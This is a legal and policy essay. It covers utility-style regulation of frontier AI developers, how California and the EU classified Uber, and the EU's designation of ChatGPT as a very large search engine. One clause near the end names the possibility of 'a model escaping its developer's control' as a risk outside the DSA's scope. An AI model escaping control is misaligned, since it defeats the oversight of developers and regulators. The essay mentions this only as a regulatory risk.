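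The main argument for regulating frontier AI developers like utilities is economic. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe how a few dominant companies could harm the businesses that build products on their models by raising prices, favouring their own products, copying successful ones and making it expensive to switch. Antitrust law can punish some of this, but cases take years, and the Supreme Court has narrowed the law. In 2009 it held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale lines to rival internet providers. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that an industry left unregulated while it is new may later be powerful enough to block regulation.

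Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the economic premise. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols, where *C* is the cost of producing a quantity and *Q* is the sum of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂:

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Goldstein and Salib argue that a rival can match the leading AI model about six months later for a small fraction of the training cost. If a model costs $2 billion to train and another $1 billion to answer all customers' questions, one company can serve everyone for $3 billion. Two companies that each train a model at full cost and divide the customers would spend $5 billion in total. If the second model costs only $100 million to train, the total falls to $3.1 billion, slightly more than one company would spend, and the barrier that protects a monopolist is largely gone. Goldstein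 and Salib add that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a company with more users no longer gains a decisive advantage in data.

The market figures support both sides. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market is concentrated, but OpenAI held half of it at the end of 2023, which suggests that a leader can lose its position quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can also harm customers, and that a temporary lead might become permanent if models learn to improve themselves better than humans can improve them.

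Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models and leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues separately for treating cloud providers as utilities, citing the danger of outages, which also led the EU and the UK to designate some of them. Cloud providers are closer to traditional utilities than model developers are, since they rent out the physical equipment that other businesses run on.

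### Equal access

An equal access duty would stop a developer from using its control of a model to favor some of the companies that depend on it over others. Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing coding tool. The OpenAI deal fell through, and another company bought Windsurf.

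Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act, which bans discrimination by common carriers. Under the draft, developers could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. They could still charge more for faster service if the terms were fair. The draft would adopt one useful duty from utility law without the rest. The FCC tried to do the same through forbearance, but under this proposal Congress would enact the duty directly.

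Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have protected Windsurf. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not in the same situation as other customers. The draft is also very broad. It has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model as an AI component that uses statistical or similar techniques to produce outputs from inputs, so a small company's spam filter could qualify. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes applying neutrality duties only where evidence shows that a provider acts as a gatekeeper. Auditors would then run standard tests to check whether the provider gave some customers slower service or steered users towards its own products.

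### Price control

Utility commissions often set prices that let a company recover its costs and earn a reasonable return. Setting AI prices this way would address the risk of large price increases after businesses and public services come to depend on a model. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) supports the idea by comparing AI models to electrical infrastructure.

The comparison with utilities is weak on price. A commission can compare the cost of a kilowatt-hour from year to year because the product stays the same. An AI developer's product changes every few months, and much of its cost is research that may fail. Goldstein and Salib consider price and quality regulation "especially pernicious" for AI because the prospect of temporary high profits attracts the money for innovation. The FCC suspended price regulation even for broadband, a far more stable product. Lower prices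 would not prevent misuse, and a commission that refused to count safety testing as a legitimate cost would give developers a reason to do less of it.

Electricity commissions also regulate companies whose wires and customers are in their territory. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, argues that the new utilities cross borders and need treaties between willing countries, which governments could join and leave quickly. Countries would have a reason to stay because they would receive a share of the taxes on the regulated companies. However, a treaty that is easy to leave would be a weak basis for setting prices over many years.

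### A duty to serve

A common carrier must generally accept any customer who will pay its standard price. This duty would protect a hospital or newspaper that a developer disliked from losing a service it could not replace. Of the four duties, it conflicts most directly with AI safety, because developers prevent some harm by refusing customers and requests. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identifies 127 distinct restrictions on how people may use models in the policies of 30 developers.

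A telephone company can carry a criminal's call without knowing what the caller says, and the law holds the caller responsible. An AI developer's system writes the answer itself, so if someone asks for help in making a pathogen more infectious, a duty to answer would make the model contribute to the harm.

One reply is that the duty to serve can have exceptions. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would not require developers to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or those on sanctions lists. It also has a clause on fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. Read literally, the clause means that the law does not require a developer to protect against these things, when its purpose must be to let the developer do so. A developer could still defend refusing service for these reasons as reasonable, but Congress would need to correct the clause.

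A better reply is that equal access does not require a duty to serve. A developer that refuses dangerous biology questions from everyone still treats similar customers alike. The hard case is a developer that offers a model with strong hacking abilities only to security companies it has vetted. That restriction may be sensible, but it could also be used to exclude a rival, so someone outside the developer would have to judge its reasons.

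This conflict has already arisen with the US government as the customer. Axios' *Anthropic to take Trump's Pentagon to court over AI dispute* (2026) reported that defence officials wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", regardless of a company's view of what was safe. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The case was not decided on a common carrier's duties, but a duty to serve every lawful use would have given the government what it wanted. Under such a duty, elected officials would decide which uses were acceptable, which some people would prefer, but a developer could not refuse dangerous uses that were legal.

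### Separation of business lines

Separation rules stop a company from owning both a utility and the businesses that depend on it. They address the conflict of interest in the Windsurf case, since a developer with no coding tool of its own would have less reason to harm someone else's. They also limit how much of the AI industry one company can control.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a strict version. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), her framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. AI companies also could not run search engines or social media. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and owns a search engine, so it would probably have to break up. Jayapal has not yet defined an "AI company", and the definition would determine how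 many other companies had to break up.

Separation would make some of these businesses less efficient. For example, a company that designs both the chip and the model can adapt each to the other. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the one on neutrality duties, models a developer's incentive to disadvantage its rivals. It concludes that separation would remove the incentive but also destroy these efficiencies, and recommends it only as a last resort, after rules on conduct. Narechania and Sitaraman are also uncertain whether chips and cloud computing should be separate, and suggest that a regulator could start with equal access rules.

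None of these four duties covers the dangers that arise during training, from theft or from a developer's internal use of a model, and supporters of utility regulation have asked for other rules to deal with them. Ramzanali, who co-wrote the neutrality proposal, told a Senate committee in July that the government should require tests of AI models before deployment (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). In *Slippery slop*, Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, recommends breaking up the largest AI companies and lists mandatory testing and independent supervision as separate measures. Jayapal's framework also includes government testing of high-risk systems, a requirement that comes from the licensing of dangerous products and is not among the duties of a common carrier.

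## Uber as a new kind of carrier and as an ordinary transport company

The 1996 definition of an information service, which keeps broadband providers out of the utility category, also came up in a dispute over Uber, whose app matches passengers with nearby drivers. In 2013, Uber told California's regulators that it only provided information over the internet and that they had no authority over it. The regulators disagreed and created a new kind of transport permit for companies like Uber. Four years later, the EU's highest court put a similar Uber service in Spain into an existing category, transport, which left each EU country free to apply its own licensing rules.

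### California's existing categories

California law already recognised three kinds of paid passenger transport. Cities and counties licensed taxis. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed charter-party carriers, such as limousine firms, and passenger stage companies, such as airport shuttles. Lyft and SideCar connected passengers with people driving their own cars, and Uber, which had started with professional limousine drivers, did the same through UberX. None of the three held a licence. CPUC staff ordered them to stop and issued $20,000 citations, then reached settlements in 2013 that let them operate under safety conditions while the commission wrote rules.

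Uber, Lyft and SideCar each argued that transport law did not apply to them. Uber compared itself to Google PowerMeter, an app that showed people their electricity use but did not make Google an electricity company. In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the CPUC answered that Google took no money from PowerMeter users, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. Lyft described its fares as voluntary donations. The commission relied on a 1965 ruling about a skating rink owner, which treated even a free ride as paid transport if the business offering it benefited. SideCar claimed an exemption for ridesharing, which covers people who share a work trip or a driver who takes someone along on a journey made for another purpose. The commission found that these drivers simply went where the passenger wanted, and it quoted a Lyft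 advertisement offering drivers up to $35 an hour.

That left a choice between taxis and charter-party carriers. Taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street, but charter-party carriers may only provide rides arranged in advance. A taxi association argued that app rides were on demand and therefore not prearranged. The CPUC held that they were prearranged, because a passenger has to download the app, accept its terms and enter a location before the car comes. This was a generous reading, given that Washington State required at least 15 minutes' notice for similar vehicles and the CPUC itself cited Uber's slogan "your on-demand private driver" when it rejected the ridesharing exemption. The ruling also affected who would regulate the companies, which would have needed local licences across the state if app rides had counted as taxi rides.

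The CPUC also declined to apply the ordinary charter-party rules. It reasoned that limousines are bought for business, while these drivers used their personal cars, so it created the "transportation network company" (TNC) as a new kind of charter-party carrier. It relied on a state law that lets it do all things "necessary and convenient" in supervising such carriers, and pointed out that in 1997 it had written special rules for companies that transport children. Because TNCs were still charter-party carriers, the commission could use its existing powers to inspect, fine and close them down from the first day.

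### The permit and the objections of taxi firms

A TNC permit is a licence in the strict sense. The company holds it, the drivers do not, and the CPUC can revoke it. The main conditions in 2013 were:

- The company had to run a national criminal background check on every driver, check driving records, and provide training.
- It had to carry insurance of at least $1 million per incident while drivers were "providing TNC services".
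- Each car had to pass a 19-point inspection, covering items such as brakes, tyres and seat belts, before its first ride and every year after that.
- The company could not own the cars, and its drivers could not accept street hails.

Companies also had to report how many ride requests drivers accepted and refused in each postcode. Taxi firms had warned that drivers would avoid poor neighbourhoods, and these figures would help the commission check whether they did.

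San Francisco's transport agency, which regulates the city's taxis, saw no reason for a third system. Taxi firms predicted that drivers would leave for the companies with lower costs. The CPUC replied that its rules were similar to the city's, and its $1 million insurance minimum did match what San Francisco required of taxi companies and exceeded the $750,000 the state required for small charter-party vehicles. But Reiskin, the head of the city agency, pointed out in *AB 2763 (Gatto)-Request for Veto* (2016) that limousine insurance had to apply around the clock and that limousine drivers faced random drug tests, while TNC drivers faced no mandatory tests. The city had also complained before the vote, in Reiskin's *Comments to the Proposed Decision* (2013), that the commission was leaving the companies to enforce critical safety rules themselves.

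Taxi firms kept the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed them on the street, but that right was worth less once people could summon a car with an app. The app companies got a single state permit, with no cap on the number of cars and no control of fares.

Uber, Lyft and SideCar had also influenced the rules. The CPUC drew on its settlements with them when it wrote the terms, and Lyft had asked for a separate regime because the existing ones would keep such services out of the market. Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) welcomed the draft and described its safeguards as ones UberX had used from the start. Uber lost its main argument, which was that the commission should not regulate it at all. But the process took nine months and needed no new statute, and a business that staff had ordered to stop in 2012 was legal by the autumn of 2013. The Next Web's *California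 becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services* (2013) noted that other states could follow the precedent. Critics of proposals for a frontier AI licence similarly worry that leading companies would shape its terms.

### Insurance between rides

On New Year's Eve 2013, just over three months after the decision, an UberX driver struck and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in a San Francisco crosswalk. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that, according to Uber, the driver had no passenger and was not on the way to pick one up. This raised the question of whether a driver who has the app open and is waiting for a request is "providing TNC services". The California Department of Insurance noted that some companies had said no, which meant their $1 million policies did not apply. Personal car insurance was also unlikely to pay, because standard policies exclude carrying passengers for money.

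The CPUC had known about that exclusion, because insurers had explained it in their comments. The commission had answered that the $1 million policy would cover any accident a personal policy did not, but it had not defined when the service began. Putting Uber in an old category would not have left this gap, since a limousine's commercial insurance applies whether or not it is carrying a passenger.

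The legislature closed most of the gap in 2014 with AB 2293. A committee analysis from the California Legislature (2014) says an earlier version would have made the company's policy pay first whenever a driver was logged on. Taxi and limousine firms wanted more cover and supported a rival bill, which CapRadio described as requiring commercial cover at all times. Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014) reports that Uber and Lyft came to support AB 2293 after amendments reduced the cover required while drivers waited for a ride. The final minimum for that period was $50,000 for one injured person and $100,000 for several, plus $200,000 of excess cover. The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance ready to review new auto insurance policies for drivers* (2014) confirms that the $1 million minimum applies only once the driver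 accepts a ride.

If a driver who has just accepted a ride causes $400,000 of injuries to a pedestrian, the required insurance covers them in full. If the accident happens a minute earlier, while the driver is still waiting for a request, the required minimum cover pays at most $250,000. The pedestrian's injuries are the same in both cases, so the distinction does more to limit the company's costs than to protect the public.

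### Drivers' status and the "personal vehicle"

The CPUC also refused to decide whether drivers were employees or independent contractors, saying that its job was public safety and that it would not "meddle into their business model". But drivers' employment status affected safety too. California's motor vehicle department ran a programme that automatically notified employers when a driver lost a licence or had an accident, but it did not let TNCs enrol non-employees. The CPUC had to accept checks every three months instead, so a driver could lose a licence in January and the company might not find out until April. The dispute over drivers' status lasted years. In 2020 California voters approved Proposition 22, which was funded by Uber, Lyft and other app companies and treats such drivers as contractors with some guaranteed benefits.

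The category's definition also soon became outdated. It depended on drivers using personal cars, but by 2016 Uber had a leasing programme for new drivers, Hertz rented cars to Lyft drivers, and another firm rented out electric cars by the hour. Reiskin argued that there was no longer any reason to treat TNCs differently from limousines. The CPUC had already narrowed the difference in April 2016, when it required state-licensed garages to inspect all charter-party vehicles, including those of TNCs, which could previously do their own inspections. Self-driving cars, which may have no driver and belong to the company, fit the TNC definition even less well. For trial services with these cars, the CPUC (2018) proposed using the older charter-party permit.

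### *Elite Taxi* and the test of decisive influence

In October 2014 a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, Elite Taxi, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/15, Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi* identifies the service in dispute as UberPop, which used non-professional drivers in their own cars, much like UberX. Neither Uber nor the drivers had the taxi licences that Barcelona required.

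The Spanish judge asked the EU Court of Justice whether Uber provided transport or an "information society service", roughly a paid online service. Uber ran UberPop from the Netherlands, and an EU country can restrict an online service based in another EU country only if the restriction is necessary for a reason such as public security or consumer protection, and proportionate to it. The restricting country must also first ask the home country to act, and notify the European Commission. These rules don't cover transport, so if Uber provided transport, Spain could require a licence in the ordinary way.

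The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle an online service, separate from the ride. But it found that Uber did more than connect them, for two reasons:

1. Uber created the supply. Without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides, and passengers would not have used them.
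2. Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and exercised some control over the quality of cars and the conduct of drivers, whom it could exclude.

The Court concluded that the app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport. The EU had no common rules for this kind of city transport, so each country could regulate it. Like the CPUC, the judges looked at what Uber controlled and gave little weight to the technology it used. A similar focus on function could make ChatGPT a search engine under EU platform law.

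### Why Airbnb came out the other way

Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to Airbnb, which lists homes for short stays. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb acted as an estate agent without the professional licence that France's Hoguet Law requires. The Court of Justice's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019) sets out why the judges classed Airbnb as an online service. The two companies differed on the points that mattered most:

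| | Uber in Spain | Airbnb in France |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set at least the maximum fare | Offered a pricing tool, but did not set or cap rents |
| Who provides the service | Selected the drivers | Did not select the hosts or homes |
| Without the platform | These drivers would not have offered rides | Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other |

Airbnb also handled payments and offered hosts liability insurance, but the Court treated these as minor additions to the listing service. The classification alone did not exempt Airbnb from the French law. France lost because it had never notified the Commission of the licence requirement, which it had to do even though the Hoguet Law was older than the duty to notify. A country that followed the procedure and met the other conditions could still restrict such a platform.

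The test depends on how much control a company actually has, so a company cannot escape transport law by calling itself an app. But control is a matter of degree, and companies can redesign their services to avoid meeting the test. If Uber let drivers choose their own fares, its case would look more like Airbnb's. One of the factors also gives companies a reason not to inspect cars or exclude dangerous drivers, because these protections for passengers count as evidence of control and make a more heavily regulated category more likely.

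### Old licences in Europe

Delano called the 2017 judgment a blow to Uber's plans in Europe, because the company could no longer expand services that let anyone with a car pick up passengers. But the Court left each country to decide whether to allow such services, so a government could still have created a permit like California's. Without one, Uber had to use licences designed for taxis and chauffeurs. In Spain, the number of these licences is limited, each is valid only in a certain area, and taxis must charge fixed public rates (Flor, Ortuño and Guirao, 2022, *Does the Implementation of Ride-Hailing Services Affect Urban Road Safety?*).

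Some of those duties fitted Uber well, because a passenger needs a competent, insured driver whether the ride comes from an app or a taxi rank. Fixed fares make sense for someone who gets into a passing taxi and cannot compare prices, but much less for someone who sees a price on a phone before booking. A cap on licences may reduce traffic, but it also protects existing owners from competition. Spain relied on its old licences, so it applied the useful duties together with restrictions meant for a different way of finding a ride.

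### Evidence on road deaths and taxi drivers' pay

The best evidence on safety is *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, by the economists Anderson and Davis (2021). Most earlier studies compared cities before and after Uber arrived, and their results conflicted. Anderson and Davis showed that the arrival date is a poor measure of Uber use, because a city centre may have thousands of rides a month while one of its suburbs has almost none. Uber's availability explained less than 3% of the variation in rides between neighbourhoods. They used Uber's own monthly data to compare rides with traffic deaths in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people.

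In that version of the study, Anderson and Davis estimated that ridesharing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths in the United States by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%. Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) summarizes a later version, which put the reduction in all road deaths at 5.4% in the areas where Uber operates. The effect was concentrated at night and at weekends, as one would expect if people took a ride instead of driving home drunk. However, the study was not an experiment, and other researchers cannot easily repeat it because the data belong to Uber.

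Uber reached US cities at different times, so Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, could compare the change in taxi drivers' earnings after it arrived with the change over the same period in cities it had not yet reached. They estimated that Uber's arrival reduced earnings by about 10%. An earlier version of the study, published by the Oxford Martin School (2017), found that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% and that existing jobs did not disappear. Taxi firms had been right to expect strong competition, though salaried drivers bore part of the loss.

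Both studies measure the effect of Uber's service without isolating the effect of the legal category. A taxi or limousine licence that allowed as many cars on the road might have prevented as many deaths and reduced taxi drivers' pay as much.

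## ChatGPT as a search engine under EU platform law

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission classified ChatGPT by what it did for people looking for information, much as the EU's highest court had classified Uber by what it did for passengers. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters had services like Google and Bing in mind. The designation gives OpenAI heavier duties, but it is not a licence.

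### The definition and the 45 million threshold

The DSA applies to "intermediary services", which broadly means services that transmit, store or help people find information from others. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) sets out the DSA's definition of an online search engine. Users must be able to search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject, and the service must return results "in any format" that contains the information they asked for.

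Every search engine has some general duties under the DSA. Heavier duties apply after the Commission designates a service, which it can do once the service averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies count their own users. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search features for the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The Commission relied on the second figure, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

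ChatGPT's user numbers were never in doubt, but the Commission first had to decide what kind of service it was. The Commission began its assessment in October 2025, and Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that it aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) noted that the Commission was still undecided in late April. The EU's €30 billion test for securities dealers works faster because everyone agrees on which firms it applies to.

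Early reports differed on when the new duties would start. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* put the deadline at the end of November 2026, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) put it at the end of December. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

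### The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine

The European Commission explained in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The decision was still unpublished three days later, according to media law scholar Tobias Mast in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), so the fuller arguments come from outside the Commission.

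The main argument for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is that it does the same job as one. If a user asks which museums in Vienna open on Mondays, Google returns a list of pages, while ChatGPT searches the web, reads some pages and writes a paragraph with links. Both services take a query on any subject and return information from the web, and the DSA doesn't require a particular format. Websites can opt out of ChatGPT's search results, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google also indexes only part of the web, and that the DSA allows for such gaps because its definition covers searches of "in principle" all websites. Google and Bing now write AI summaries too, so a test that required a list of links would fit even those services less well each year.

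Lorente and Gardhouse also cite a recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It treats a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer as one way of providing a search engine under the DSA. The recital is not binding and came two years after the definition, but it is good evidence that the legislature accepted the broader reading.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues from the DSA's purpose, which is to control risks to society. It contends that the law's critics could hardly want it to omit a service that so many people use for news. The article cites an estimate that chatbots send readers to publishers' websites 95.7% less often than traditional search does. Such figures are a strong reason to regulate chatbots, but they are weak evidence of what "search engine" meant in 2022, when the DSA was adopted.

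### The objection that ChatGPT writes its own answers

A search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote, whereas ChatGPT composes its own text. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini explains that this matters because the DSA applies only to intermediaries. The law has traditionally assumed that intermediaries are neutral towards the content they handle and have no editorial responsibility for it.

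The words "in any format" only partly resolve this objection. They allow a search engine to return a summary, but they don't establish that a company whose system writes the summary is still an intermediary. That probably depends on the task. ChatGPT does something close to what a search engine does when it condenses three news reports about a closed bridge, but it isn't returning anyone else's information when it drafts a wedding speech.

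The DSA names three types of intermediary, which transmit information, store it temporarily or host it for users, but it does not assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store users' queries. That reading is strained, since few people type a query in order to have it stored. But the same difficulty applies to Google and Bing, which the DSA was plainly meant to cover, so a court would have little reason to exclude only ChatGPT on that ground.

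The Commission has a stronger case for classifying ChatGPT's web search as a search engine than the US Federal Communications Commission had for classifying broadband, which fitted parts of two definitions. ChatGPT's web search fits most of one definition, which does not specify what form the results must take.

### Why the Commission did not call it a platform

The DSA's other heavily regulated category is the "very large online platform". A platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, as Reddit does with posts. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are private, so hosting them doesn't make ChatGPT a platform.

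Custom GPTs come much closer to making ChatGPT a platform. Paying users can build these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is therefore a platform as well as a search engine. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so the Commission could not assume that the number exceeds 45 million.

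Stan (2026) emphasises liability in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Under the "safe harbour" rule, a company that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. If ChatGPT falsely stated that a dentist had a conviction for fraud, a platform label might help OpenAI argue that the statement was third-party content.

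This concern is reasonable, but the label would not have settled whether OpenAI is protected from liability. The safe harbour for hosts covers information that users supplied, and a court could refuse to apply it to text that OpenAI's model wrote, whatever category ChatGPT was in. If search engines are hosts, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, OpenAI could try the same defence under ChatGPT's present label. The Commission's announcement doesn't mention liability, and the fact that most conversations are private is enough to explain the choice.

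### The duties from January 2027

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists the additional duties of a very large service. For OpenAI, the main ones are:

- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and users' health, as well as the risk that it spreads illegal content.
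- **Audit.** An independent auditor, whom OpenAI selects, must check its compliance every year.
- **Researcher access.** OpenAI must give approved researchers internal data for studying these risks.
- **Advertising archive.** OpenAI must publish each advertisement with the advertiser's name, the dates, the targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, and keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last appears.
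- **Recommendations.** Users must have at least one option for recommendations that does not rely on profiling them.

The Commission supervises these duties together with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The risk assessment suits a chatbot well. Bassini notes that no other EU rule required a company to assess such risks in the finished application, and that the Commission could now ask for safeguards such as an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger. Researcher access could also be valuable. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could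 study whether ChatGPT does the same.

Other DSA duties fit ChatGPT less well. It is unclear when a chatbot "recommends" something. If an answer that draws on a user's past conversations counts as a recommendation, OpenAI may have to offer a version that does not use them. The DSA also entitles researchers to study publicly accessible data without special approval. This gives them millions of posts on a social network but much less on ChatGPT, where nearly all conversations are private.

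Two of the DSA's advertising protections would also not apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, because the DSA addresses them to providers of online platforms. One requires a label on each advertisement showing who paid for it, and the other bans advertisements based on profiling minors, though PPC Land includes both among the advertising rules that now matter. OpenAI must still consider minors and advertising in its risk assessment, but that gives it more discretion than a ban would.

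Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform $150 million to €260 million a year. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a smaller rival that has just reached 45 million users.

Enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. The Commission designated the shopping service Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. If a case against OpenAI took as long, the company would probably replace the model in question several times before the decision.

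### Conversations without web search, and training

ChatGPT can also answer from what its model learned in training, without searching the web. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives an example from a local election. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for, which is more likely to change someone's vote. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped draft the DSA, objected that the chatbot carries risks that the strictest duties don't cover, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*.

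The Commission may be able to extend its supervision beyond ChatGPT's search service. OpenAI must assess that service and any "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model answering from memory is a search engine, because it retrieves knowledge that came from the web. This reads the definition too broadly, since such a model doesn't search websites when it answers.

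They have a better argument about how people use the product. ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search, and one estimate they cite is that it does so for 46% of prompts. If the law applied only to answers that used the web, a user might move between covered and uncovered answers within one conversation without noticing, and OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, even if the answers became less accurate.

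Past designations point towards a narrower scope. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. However, X's chatbot Grok operates inside a social network the Commission had already designated, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026. Similar chatbots can therefore have different duties depending on the product that contains them.

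The DSA applies less directly to training. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that a risk assessment could consider how OpenAI designed its model, including the training data, because these choices affect the answers people receive. But the DSA gives the Commission no power to approve a training run or to supervise a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Designation depends on the number of users, so a developer that sells only to businesses could have a more capable model than OpenAI's and not be designated. The AI Act has a separate category for the most capable models.

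### One answer under three laws

In August 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of the free version of ChatGPT and its cheaper Go subscription. Suppose a user in Warsaw asks the free version for running shoes that are easy on a sore knee. ChatGPT searches the web, summarises several reviews with links and shows an advertisement from a shoe retailer. Three laws apply to this one answer:

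| Law | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Assess the risks of how ChatGPT selects sources and advertisements; put the advertisement in the public archive; give researchers data | European Commission, with Ireland's media regulator |
| AI Act | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI; mark generated text in a machine-readable way; document the model and have a copyright policy for its training | The Commission's AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product |
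| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Have a legal basis for using the conversation; explain that use; assess high-risk processing in advance; respond to requests for access or deletion | Ireland's Data Protection Commission |

PPC Land reports that OpenAI initially selected advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. In this example, the topic includes the user's sore knee. The GDPR gives health information extra protection, so OpenAI would need a stronger legal basis than usual to use it in choosing an advertisement. The DSA would require OpenAI to include the retailer's advertisement in a public archive, but not the user's question.

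If the advertisement had been for a fake painkiller, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of such advertisements, while the Irish data protection authority could ask whether OpenAI had used information about the user's health to help select the advertisement. They would be examining different failures, but OpenAI might have to explain the same advertising system twice. A change that satisfied one authority could also create more work to satisfy the other. For instance, keeping more conversations for researchers would mean holding more personal data.

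The AI Act partly addresses duplication. When a company builds an AI model into a designated platform or search engine, the model is subject to the DSA's risk assessment, so under one of the Act's recitals, the company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover, which might include a model escaping its developer's control. The recital guides interpretation but does not bind the authorities, and it doesn't specify which duties correspond. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

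The DSA has no similar link to data protection law. It applies without prejudice to the GDPR, so OpenAI can reuse the facts and analysis from its DSA risk assessment but must still carry out a data protection assessment wherever the GDPR requires one.

OpenAI needs no authorisation under any of the three laws, so its position is easier than that of EU crypto firms that need two authorisations to transfer one token.

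If the user then asks whether to rest the knee or keep running, and ChatGPT answers without searching, the AI Act and the GDPR still apply. Whether OpenAI's heavier DSA duties also cover the answer depends on the unresolved question of related systems, even though bad advice about the knee could do more harm than bad advice about shoes.

### What a Digital Markets Act designation would add

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a separate EU law that regulates how "gatekeepers", such as Google and Apple, treat the businesses and rivals that depend on them. Its list of covered services includes search engines but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched".

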